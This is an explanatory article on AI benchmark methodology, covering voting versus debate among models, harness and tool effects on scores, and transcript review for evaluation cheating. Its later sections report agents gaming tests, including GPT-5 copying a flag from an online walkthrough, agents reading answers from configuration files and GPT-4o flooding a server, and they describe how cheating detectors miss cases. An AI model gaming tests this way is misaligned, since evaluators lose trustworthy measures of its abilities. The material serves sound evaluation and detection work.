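That figure changes if the examinees share errors. Three examinees who always make the same mistakes score 70% however they vote. Voting can even lower the score. The model in the earlier example averages 70% because it always gets half the questions right and has a 40% chance on each of the others. On the harder half, most votes go to the wrong answer, so a majority of three copies is right only 35.2% of the time and the total falls to 67.6%.

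According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), *N* correlated votes are worth *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, votes from eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models graded the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and their votes were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items.

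Different models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

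An examiner should therefore calculate the voting baseline from the members' actual first answers. If shared errors limit that vote to 70%, a discussion that reaches 75% has improved on it, even though 75% is below the figure for independent examinees.

### The medical council

The study by Shaikh and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest because it used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, but it recorded the first answers, which makes this comparison possible. The council took the 325 questions without images or tables from the public sample of the US medical licensing exam.

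| Exam stage | Single GPT-4, two earlier studies | Majority of the five first answers | Consensus after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (biomedical science) | 81% and 88% | 94% | 97% |
| Step 2 (clinical knowledge) | 82% and 86% | 90% | 93% |
| Step 3 (independent practice) | 90% and 90% | 93% | 94% |

The single-model scores come from other researchers, who used different prompts. The council's prompt told each copy to restate the question, challenge its assumptions and reason step by step, which may explain some of the council's lead. More than half of the improvement at each stage was already present in the first-round vote, even when measured against the better of the two earlier scores.

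Discussion then added eight or ten correct answers out of 325, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. In the main comparison, the five copies' first answers differed on 65 questions. The majority was wrong on 19 of these, and the council corrected 10 of them. The majority was right on the other 46, and the council overturned 2. This is some evidence that discussion helped, but the numbers are small. The ratio of corrections to new errors is 5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 22.8. The council never reached the right answer when all five copies had started with a wrong one.

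The comparison also favours discussion because the council used more computation than the vote. The vote used five answers, while the council went through further rounds of five answers each, plus the facilitator's summaries. Shaikh and colleagues didn't test whether a vote over more separate answers would have done as well.

### Discussion and voting at equal cost

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions, each time using five copies of the same small model. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone and 76.9% by majority vote, while the best form of debate reached 73.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The vote used only answers given before any debate, so it also took less computation.

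Debate scored lower than voting on average mainly because it changed correct arithmetic answers to wrong ones. A vote among copies of Qwen scored 99% on arithmetic, compared with 76% after two rounds of debate in which every copy saw all the others' answers. On the five sets that didn't involve calculation, these two rounds matched the vote or beat it by up to 2.7 points.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each examinee keeps a tally for every option and adds one whenever somebody gives that option. An examinee with a tally of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one answers correctly 70% of the time. If it reads five answers from examinees like itself, 3.5 of them are right on average, so its tally for the right answer becomes 10.5 out of 15, which is still 70%. A particular discussion can move the group either way, but the expected belief in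 the right answer stays the same (such a process is called a martingale). The argument assumes that examinees treat messages as votes. A model that recognises a sound correction would improve on average, and Choi and colleagues did raise accuracy by giving correct answers more influence.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models. It compared three copies of a model debating for three rounds with a vote over nine separate answers, so that both methods generated the same number of answers.

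| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer everywhere in the table but never clearly beat the vote. It also processed 3.4 times as many tokens, because every copy read the others' messages. Teams of three different models scored about one point below a vote over separate answers from the same models.

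In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group of models beat one answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also give several answers. Most of those 53 wins had been small enough to be noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the share may not be typical of the field.

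Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 hard multiple-choice questions. Debate among five copies scored 56.7%, and a vote over 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much. But the debating copies unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. Agreement after a discussion is therefore much weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement before it.

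A few experiments favour discussion. In *MADIAVE* (2025), which asked GPT-4o to infer unstated attributes of products, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%, each with ten calls to the model. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested clinical prediction and found that repeated sampling from one prompt barely improved on a single answer. A panel of three specialist roles with a procedure for resolving disputes used fewer tokens than repeated sampling and scored 87.5 on a combined measure of accuracy (F1). A simple vote reached 85.8 with less than half the panel's computation, so most of the panel's advantage didn't depend on discussion.

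### When partners know different things

Group members who see the same materials, like the five copies of GPT-4, can't give one another new facts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses this to argue that one ideal reasoner with the full context does at least as well as a group passing messages derived from that context. Real models don't extract everything from what they read, so discussion may still help them reason, though more attempts or longer thinking may help too.

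Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a model a puzzle in which each held different facts. Every copy saw the shared facts, which favoured a wrong candidate, and two of six private facts, which favoured the right one. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote over 30 separate answers scored 1.0% using about the same number of tokens. This gain does not show that the copies pooled their facts, because random guessing would score 25% and debate with irrelevant messages taken from other puzzles scored 24.8%. A single copy with all the facts scored 92.5%, so the copies could solve the puzzle, but they seldom passed on what they knew. All five mentioned both of their private facts on only 6% of puzzles.

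### How models weigh a partner's answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how a model revises its answers after receiving advice. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then showed it an answer from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. They used that accuracy to calculate how much an ideal examinee's confidence should change. Advice that contradicted Gemma's answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while advice that agreed changed it 1.1 times as much, which is close to ideal.

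Given contradictory advice, Gemma also changed its answer more often when the harness hid its first answer (85% of the time) than when the harness showed it (39%). GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answer more often when they could see it. Two discuss exams with the same questions and partner could therefore produce quite different scores if only one prompt includes the model's first answer.

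Models can also defer too little to a better partner. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four models four rounds of open discussion. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than their best member in relative terms, so a team whose best member scored 80% might have scored anywhere from about 75% to 47%. Telling a team which member knew most about a question didn't close the gap, and larger teams did worse. Members tended to compromise between expert and inexpert views, which also limited the damage when one member had been told to sabotage the group.

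A discussion partner's rank can also affect how far a model shifts its answer. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), models defended an estimate in an audit. Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemma shifted their estimates further when a senior partner challenged them than when a peer did, while Claude Opus and most versions of GPT-6 showed no clear difference.

### Two-stage exams for students

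Two-stage exams measure individual and group performance separately. Students answer alone and hand in their papers, then answer the same or similar questions in small groups. The individual stage usually carries most of the marks, which limits the reward for free-riding. If the weights are 85% and 15%, a student who scores 50% alone and 90% with a group gets only 56% overall.

Research on human teams gives some idea of what the group stage measures, though it comes from set tasks, such as ranking survival equipment, rather than classroom exams. According to the studies that Pappu and colleagues review, teams can match their best member when they know who the expert is and someone can demonstrate that an answer is right. When they don't know who the expert is, they usually beat only their average member. A high group score is therefore reasonable evidence that somebody in the group could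 solve the problems and persuade the rest, but little evidence that each student could solve them.

Models may behave differently from students in the same format. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared people and models that made a private choice before a group discussion, and the models' later choices followed their peers more closely than the people's did. Students can also learn from the discussion, and a later individual test can detect that learning. A model's parameters stay fixed during an exam, so nothing from the discussion remains once the harness clears the text.

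### Designing a discuss exam

The harness should save every model's answer before any message arrives, and the examiner should score these answers so that models have a reason to put effort into the first attempt. The saved answers provide the solo score and the voting baseline. Comparing them with the final answers shows how many wrong answers the discussion corrected and how many right ones it spoiled. If a round corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, a group that starts at 70% gains 2 percentage points and a group that starts at 80% loses 2. The designer also has to decide whether models can see their saved answers during the discussion, and apply that choice to every model.

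Scores are comparable only if every examinee has the same partner, with the same facts, tools and description. A scripted partner is the easiest to control, though it can't answer the examinee's questions. If the partner is right on a random half of the exam questions, an examinee that always adopts its answer scores 50%, so a higher score requires some judgement about when to agree. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) adds a useful control by presenting the same suggested answer without attributing it to anyone. If models change their answers just as often in that case, the partner's identity had no effect.

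Limiting the number of turns loses little accuracy when everyone has the same information. Ferreira and colleagues found that ten mixed teams were 84.6% accurate before any exchange and 87.2% accurate after one, with no further gain through five rounds. Long discussions can also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. When Ferreira and colleagues corrected this problem in their own experiment, a 1.8-point disadvantage for debate disappeared. But partners who hold different facts may need more turns to share them.

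The examiner can then report four scores, each of which supports a different claim.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Each model's first answers | What the model can do alone |
| Majority vote of the first answers | What several answers are worth without discussion |
| Each model's final answers | How well the model does with these partners |
| The group's final answers | What this group can do under this procedure |

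If one model scores 70% alone and another scores 90%, and both score 90% after discussing their answers, their average has risen by 10 points. Their separate scores show that the weaker model gained 20 points, the stronger one gained nothing, and neither did better than the stronger model did alone.

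## How designers keep scores comparable

Two evaluators can give the same model the same questions under different conditions. While searching its transcripts for cheating, CAISI realised that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state a preferred setting. An agent with internet access can look up documentation or even the published fix, so the two sets of scores didn't measure quite the same thing. A designer can prevent such differences by fixing the exam's conditions, but each condition has drawbacks.

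### Rules about what is allowed

CAISI recommends that benchmark developers publish the rules and level of access that every evaluator should use, and that evaluators put the rules in the prompt. Otherwise, models may interpret an unclear task in different ways, which affects their scores.

CAISI's own prompts had this problem. On Cybench, they hadn't told models not to look up walkthroughs or answer strings. On CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a known security flaw, the old rule was too broad. It limited the model to the information, files and machines provided, and warned that it would fail if it looked up exploits or further details of the flaw. Taken literally, the rule also barred the model from downloading the target's source code to study it, which human researchers often do and CAISI thought reasonable.

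The new rule lets the model download and inspect the source code but forbids it to look up detailed analyses or exploit code. A second new rule requires the model to use the specified flaw, and causing the required effect in another way counts as a failure. GPT-4o would therefore no longer earn a point for flooding a server with data.

Rules are easy to write, but evaluators also have to enforce them. CAISI suggests discarding attempts that break a rule if violations are rare, and adding an automatic check to the grader if they are common. Designers can close some loopholes without a rule, by deleting the project history that contains a fix or adding hidden tests that a model can't tailor its code to.

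### Full, filtered or no internet access

Full internet access is sometimes the most realistic way to find the upper limit of a model's ability, but it gives the designer the least control because pages change between tests and some contain the answers. Removing access solves both problems but also takes away legitimate help.

CAISI based its policy on what its agents had used the internet for. Most often, they installed software packages. In security exercises, they also read documentation and short guides to programming languages, and in some cryptography exercises they used FactorDB, a public database of the factors of large numbers. CAISI therefore decided to run coding tests fully offline and to let agents in security tests install packages and visit approved sites. It plans to keep monitoring what agents try to reach, in case the policy blocks something they should have.

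An offline coding score is weaker evidence about an assistant that can normally read documentation. The evaluator also has to install in advance any package a task might need.

A filter can list either the sites a model may visit or the sites it may not. A list of approved sites will omit some useful pages, which can make a model look less capable than it is in ordinary use. A blocklist leaves most of the web open, but it misses copies of the answers on unlisted sites. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page summarising Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on the exam of that name, describes a blocklist of sources known to discuss the exam. To catch what the blocklist missed, Anthropic also had another model review the transcripts, and marked answers wrong if they were confirmed to come from such sources.

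### The same documents for every model

Two agents with the same access to the web may still use different search engines. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, removes this difference by replacing the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of BrowseComp's questions. The researchers tested models from 2025 with several search engines over the same documents. The table compares BM25, an older method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model that matches by meaning.

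| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |

Changing only the search engine, from BM25 to a better one, more than doubled the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 and changed the ranking. With BM25, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 29 more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4, a lead that could be due to chance. With the better search engine, Claude Opus 4 answered 62 more correctly than Gemini, a lead much less likely to be due to chance. If each company had tested its model with its own search engine, nobody could have told how much of the difference came from the models.

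A fixed collection also lets a designer measure how well a model finds documents separately from how well it reads them. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the documents that supported each answer, it scored 93.5%, so its low scores with search came mostly from not finding the right documents.

Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours building the collection, which leaves out about a third of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Some were left out because o3, which proposed the supporting pages, couldn't supply any, and others because the researchers couldn't download a page or confirm the evidence. The remaining questions may therefore favour material that o3 finds easily. The collection is also plain text, so it can't test whether an agent can handle interactive pages or a changing web.

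Even when every model searches the same documents, scores depend on how much of each document the search tool shows. In the main tests, models saw only the first 512 tokens of each result. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score with the better search engine rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. A fixed collection also doesn't prevent memorisation. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and o3 may have seen BrowseComp in training, since without search they did much better than the other models.

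### Private and newly written questions

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a model to memorise them or find them online. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, publishes some tasks for practice and scores leading models on others. It calls the scored tasks "semi-private" because they pass through the model companies' servers, where they could leak. The companies must agree not to keep the data. ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores over time, since a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

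One exam doesn't allow web search because a model's queries could reveal the tasks. Any exam that combines secret questions with open search has this problem, since each query can give part of a question to an outside company. Questions about recent events, as in LiveBrowseComp, don't need to be secret at first, but they go out of date, so designers have to keep writing new ones.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key for errors or judging whether the questions measure what they should. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by publishing its testing code and recordings of models playing individual games.

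### Limits on calls, time and money

Given the same tools, one model may use them far more than another. In the BM25 tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 23 searches per question, Claude Opus 4 averaged 11 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 7. A limit of ten searches would have constrained GPT-5 much more than Gemini. Such a limit is reasonable if the designer wants to know what each model can do with ten searches, but not if the aim is to find the most each can achieve.

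The unit used to limit help also affects whether scores are comparable. With a limit on the number of calls, the amount of help can vary greatly, since one call might return a short extract and another a full answer from a second language model. With a time limit, it depends partly on how busy the company's servers are. A spending limit covers every kind of help, but prices change, so the same budget may buy a different amount of help when an evaluator repeats the test a year later.

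A stated spending limit makes scores comparable only if the evaluator applies it. ARC Prize calculates spending from public retail prices, which lets others check the sums, and says no semi-private run may cost more than $10,000. Yet the 12 runs it published for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, each cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

### Deducting for help or reporting it separately

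A designer can deduct points for help instead of limiting it. Suppose model A scores 0.71 with an average of five calls per question, and model B scores 0.66 with one call. With a deduction of 0.01 points per call, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.65. With a deduction of 0.02, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.64. The ranking reverses at 0.0125 points per call, so which model comes first depends on the deduction the designer chooses.

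A stated penalty also tests whether models respond to it, and many do so poorly. A designer who wants to measure that ability should include the penalty in the instructions. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of ARC Prize's tests, scores models on how many actions they need compared with people, but doesn't tell them how the scoring works. The penalty for extra actions can therefore lower their scores without giving them a reason to play differently.

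Reporting the use of help alongside accuracy lets readers decide how much weight to give each. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of calls, time and tokens alongside answer quality. It also calculates a tool-efficiency score by dividing the result on each question by the number of calls, then averaging over the questions on which the model made a call. This score needs careful interpretation because a correct answer after one needless call earns 1, while a correct answer that needed three calls earns a third. The score also leaves out questions the model answered without a call, so it gives no credit for knowing when to do without help.

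### The same questions with and without help

An examiner can measure how much outside help contributes by running the same questions with and without it. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. In the run with tools, the model could search the web and run code, and it also had periodic summaries of its earlier work, so the 7.9-point gain reflects the combined effect of all three.

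Companies don't always publish scores both with and without tools. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only scores with tools on the same exam, 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Mythos Preview without tools scored within half a point of Astra with tools. Anyone who saw those two scores without their labels would conclude that the models were equally good at the same task.

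Even a pair of totals, such as 120 out of 200 questions right without tools and 142 right with them, can hide how a model did on individual questions.

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| Wrong without tools | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

The net gain is 22 questions, or 11 percentage points, from 30 gains and 8 losses. Another model could have the same totals with 22 gains and no losses, and would be the better choice for someone who needs right answers to stay right. The table also shows that the first model would score 150 out of 200 if it always kept the right answer when either of its two answers was right.

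Using the same questions also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% margin of error on the 11-point gain is about 6 points. The margin would have been about 9 points if the designer had used one set of 200 questions without tools and a different set of 200 with tools.

Some differences between a model's results with and without tools will be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If a model had a 70% chance of getting each of 200 questions right and tools made no difference, an examiner would expect about 42 questions to change from wrong to right and about 42 from right to wrong. Running the version without tools twice shows how many answers change by chance. Having the model attempt each question several times gives a better estimate of the tools' effect.

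Li and colleagues ran eight systems with and without tools on six sets of questions. On SimpleQA, tools raised average accuracy by 25.9 percentage points. On SQuAD v2, which includes questions that have no answer, tools lowered it by 7.4 points, although more than half of that drop came from one system, SearchR1. The effect also varied between models on the same questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o rose from 42.4% to 73.2% with tools, while the much newer GPT-5.4 fell from 46.2% to 40.4%.

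### Gains and losses in a vision model

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, through training. The models answered questions about detailed images and could use a tool to crop and enlarge part of the picture. The reward depended only on the final answer. Every 80 training steps, the researchers tested both models on six benchmarks in paired runs, with and without the tool. They then measured gains and losses separately, and distinguished answers that changed after a tool call from those that changed when the tool was available but unused.

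Both models improved, and most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. By Ma and colleagues' measure, changes in the tool's effect accounted for 30% of the overall change in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL. Losses from tool use fell in both models. Gains from tool calls rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, but declined in Qwen3-VL as fewer unaided mistakes remained to correct. An examiner who looked only at the rising scores with the tool might have concluded that the models were getting much better at using it.

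On three of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL failed 370 questions from the start and still failed them after training, even with the tool available. It hadn't called the tool on 271 of them. The researchers looked at 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. Many of its remaining mistakes were therefore missed chances to get help, which readers couldn't have known from the accuracy scores alone.

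The study also shows that a "no tools" run has to leave out the description of the tool. In a separate check, Ma and colleagues described the tool in the prompt but prevented the models from using it. Average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-VL. With a working tool, Qwen3-VL scored 61.2%, a gain of 8.2 points over the run that left out the description. The gain would have appeared to be 21.2 points if measured against the run with the tool disabled. These results concern one tool, and search or a code interpreter might behave differently.

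### One model under two harnesses

A harness can change a score without giving the model any outside help. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives Astra's results under two harnesses. The Standard harness offers the same minimal interface to every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

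| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The lowest score with the Provider Adapter was 34 points above the highest with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also cost 34% to 60% less, depending on the setting. Because it changed two things at once, the results don't show how much each change contributed.

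OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) offers an explanation from tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

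Score comparisons can mislead when they leave out the harness. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed Astra's different settings. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without that caveat. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

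The scores in an earlier comparison came from different question sets as well as different harnesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones.

### Standard conditions or each model's best conditions

ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal interface makes comparisons across companies consistent. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface. Adding tools would also weaken the comparison with people, because ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. In a separate trial, Astra could write and run its own code, and ARC Prize treated the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

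Testing a model under its best conditions also gives credit for the engineering around it. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 completed all the levels of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that Nvidia built, compared with its earlier score of 30.2%. Some harnesses work only on the games they were designed for. Noqta, a technology blog, describes an ARC Prize test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using one such harness, scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, though a blog is weak evidence for the exact figures.

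OpenAI argues that an identical interface can still be unfair. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products retain that reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests the model under conditions ChatGPT users don't encounter. Human players can remember why they made their last move, so the old harness may have handicapped the model compared with people, too. The Decoder also suggests that ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If so, the models weren't tested under equal conditions even by ARC Prize's own standard.

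OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the claim that memory settings matter a great deal. It is harder to choose the best test conditions without simply picking the ones that give the highest score. OpenAI's table reports each model's highest score at any reasoning setting. For Astra, that was 99.9% at the "high" setting. The "max" setting gave 98.6%, but the difference may be chance because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

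ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder, suggested a compromise that would prohibit harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allow general settings available to every customer. Companies could then use different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue", as long as testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results from both harnesses under separate labels.

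Which result is fairer depends on the claim. Someone asking how models compare with the same minimal support should use the Standard scores. A company choosing a product should care more about performance with the settings it would use, provided that the rival models also had their best settings. Neither can answer their question by comparing Astra's Provider Adapter score (99.9%) with Claude Opus 5's Standard score (30.2%).

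## How reviewers check how an answer was reached

Even when every model works under the same conditions, reviewers have to read the transcripts to see how a model reached a particular answer. In a Cybench hacking exercise, two models can submit the same correct string, one after breaking into the target system and the other after finding a published walkthrough.

CAISI had language models read the transcripts first because there were too many for people to read, and spot checks can easily miss something as rare as successful cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system, and its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains what the team learned from building it.

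### From transcript to confirmed case

A review starts with collecting the transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing them in one database with details of the model, tools and limits, and reading some by hand before automating anything. Successes in unusually few steps are worth reading, as are cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones, because both can point to a shortcut. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI, METR and other organisations wrote the guide. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI contributed several of its own practices to the guide, so the guide isn't independent confirmation of them.

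The reviewers then write a rubric for each benchmark. CAISI's rubrics list the known ways to cheat, with examples of what should and shouldn't count, and include an "other" category for anything new. A rubric for Cybench might count downloading a walkthrough as cheating, but not reading the manual for a programming language. Reviewers separately record whether the cheating led directly to a successful solution, which distinguishes failed attempts to cheat from those that inflated the score.

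A reviewing model receives the rubric, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution. CAISI added the score because reviewing models had trouble determining from the transcript whether the attempt had succeeded. Adding the intended solution made reviews much more reliable on hacking exercises, where designers hide the answer strings in so many ways that a legitimate discovery can look like a shortcut. In one attempt, GPT-5 did take a shortcut by downloading an online walkthrough, searching it for the letters "HTB", which matched the answer format, and submitting the string it found.

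Three models review each transcript. For each kind of cheating it detects, a model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the three confidences and reports detections that average at least 5. For example, it reports a detection with confidences of 9, 8 and 1, which average 6, but not one with 9, 3 and 1, which average about 4.3. Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake, but it can't correct a mistake that all three make.

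People then read the numbered messages and decide whether the model cheated. CAISI keeps their decisions and uses them to test later versions of the system. When the reviewing models disagree, the rubric may be unclear, so the team revises it and runs the review again. CAISI's reviewers also raised fewer false alarms after it rewrote its exam rules to be clearer to the models being tested.

Dubois and colleagues found that reviewing models sometimes continued the task in the transcript instead of grading it. Reviewing models may also report content that isn't there, but requiring them to cite the relevant passage makes this less likely. Different models can interpret the same rubric differently, so the guide advises repeating the validation whenever the reviewing model changes.

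### Why the first pass should flag too much

CAISI made its first-pass reviewers deliberately "overzealous", for example by asking them to flag every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People can dismiss a false alarm, but they may never look at a transcript that the first pass didn't flag.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a copied answer. A strict first pass flags 12 transcripts, 11 of them correctly. A broad one flags 100, including 19 of the 20 copies. With the broad pass, reviewers have 88 more transcripts to read, but they find 8 more copied answers and still don't have to read the other 900.

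Searching for a few keywords is usually too narrow. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals. The search found a few, but reading the transcripts turned up clear refusals that used none of those words. Similarly, a search for "walkthrough" would miss a model that opened one without using that word.

A broad first pass still finds only the cases its criteria cover. Flagging every web search would not have caught the agents that found a Cybench answer in a configuration file. Checking every success against the intended solution might have caught them, so there is good reason to use both criteria.

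Automated review also costs money. In their study of medical exams, Wang and colleagues spent $221 on the model that judged the results, compared with $384 on running their main search agent.

### Precision, recall and missed cases

A detector's precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. In the example with 1,000 transcripts, the strict pass has a precision of 92% (11 of 12) and a recall of 55% (11 of 20). The broad pass has a precision of 19% and a recall of 95%.

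Wang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of their detector of leaked answers. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read what the agent had retrieved and reported a leak only if the retrieved text contained both the exact wording of the question and the correct answer. On Medbullets, the detector had 83.3% recall and 100% precision, judged against human labels for the first 160 questions. On MedQA, people checked only the cases that the detector had flagged, so they could measure precision, which was 94.85%, but not recall.

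The recall of 83.3% is based on very few leaks. The detector flagged only 10 turns (single steps of an agent's search) in all of Medbullets, so it must have found either 5 of 6 leaks or 10 of 12. If it found 5 of 6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to over 99%, so the detector might miss hardly any leaks or more than half of them. The precision on MedQA is more reliable, since it is consistent with 37 correct flags out of 39.

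Recall also depends on the definition of a leak. Wang and colleagues instructed the detector not to flag practice questions with a changed patient age or laboratory value, or pages from which the agent could deduce the answer. These rules help avoid penalizing legitimate research. But a page that spells out the answer in different words doesn't count as a leak, so the detector can miss it without lowering recall.

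Missed leaks usually leave a score too high, because a model that finds the answer will normally give it. If a detector with 83.3% recall and perfect precision finds 10 leaks, there were probably about 12. If those 10 answers are marked wrong on a 100-question exam, the two missed leaks could still inflate the score by up to two points. False alarms have the opposite effect, because a correct answer reached without a leak may lose its point unless people check the flags before changing any scores. At a precision of 94.85%, about one flag in 20 is a false alarm.

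To estimate how much a detector misses, people have to read some of the transcripts it didn't flag. Dubois and colleagues recommend this, and advise that the readers shouldn't know what the detector decided. A small sample gives only limited reassurance. If a detector left 90 transcripts unflagged and seven of them contained copied answers, people reading a random sample of 30 would still miss all seven about 5% of the time.

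NIST accordingly labels its rates of successful cheating as lower bounds, since checking the reported cases can't recover any that the system never flagged.

### Four ways to rescore an answer

Once people have confirmed that a model copied some answers, the examiner has to decide what to do with the score. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Reviewers confirm leaks on 10 questions, and the model got 9 of those right, along with 51 of the other 90. In a rerun with the leaked source blocked, it gets 4 of the 10 right.

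| Treatment of the 10 answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count the correct ones as correct | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Count all of them as wrong | 51 of 100 | 51% |
| Discard them | 51 of 90 | 56.7% |
| Rerun them without the source | (51 + 4) of 100 | 55% |

If the score is meant to show what the model can do without the leak, each treatment assumes something different about those 10 questions. Counting the copied answers as correct assumes the model would have got 9 right anyway. Counting them as wrong assumes it would have got none. Discarding them assumes it would have done as well as on the other 90 questions, getting between 5 and 6 right. This last assumption is unlikely to hold if agents search longer on hard questions and so find more leaks there.

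The rerun measures what was previously assumed, but only on a small scale. Chance alone could change the result by a question or two, and the model might find another copy of the answer. Blocking a site can also remove useful pages unrelated to the leak. Rerunning each question several times gives a steadier estimate, if the examiner has the resources.

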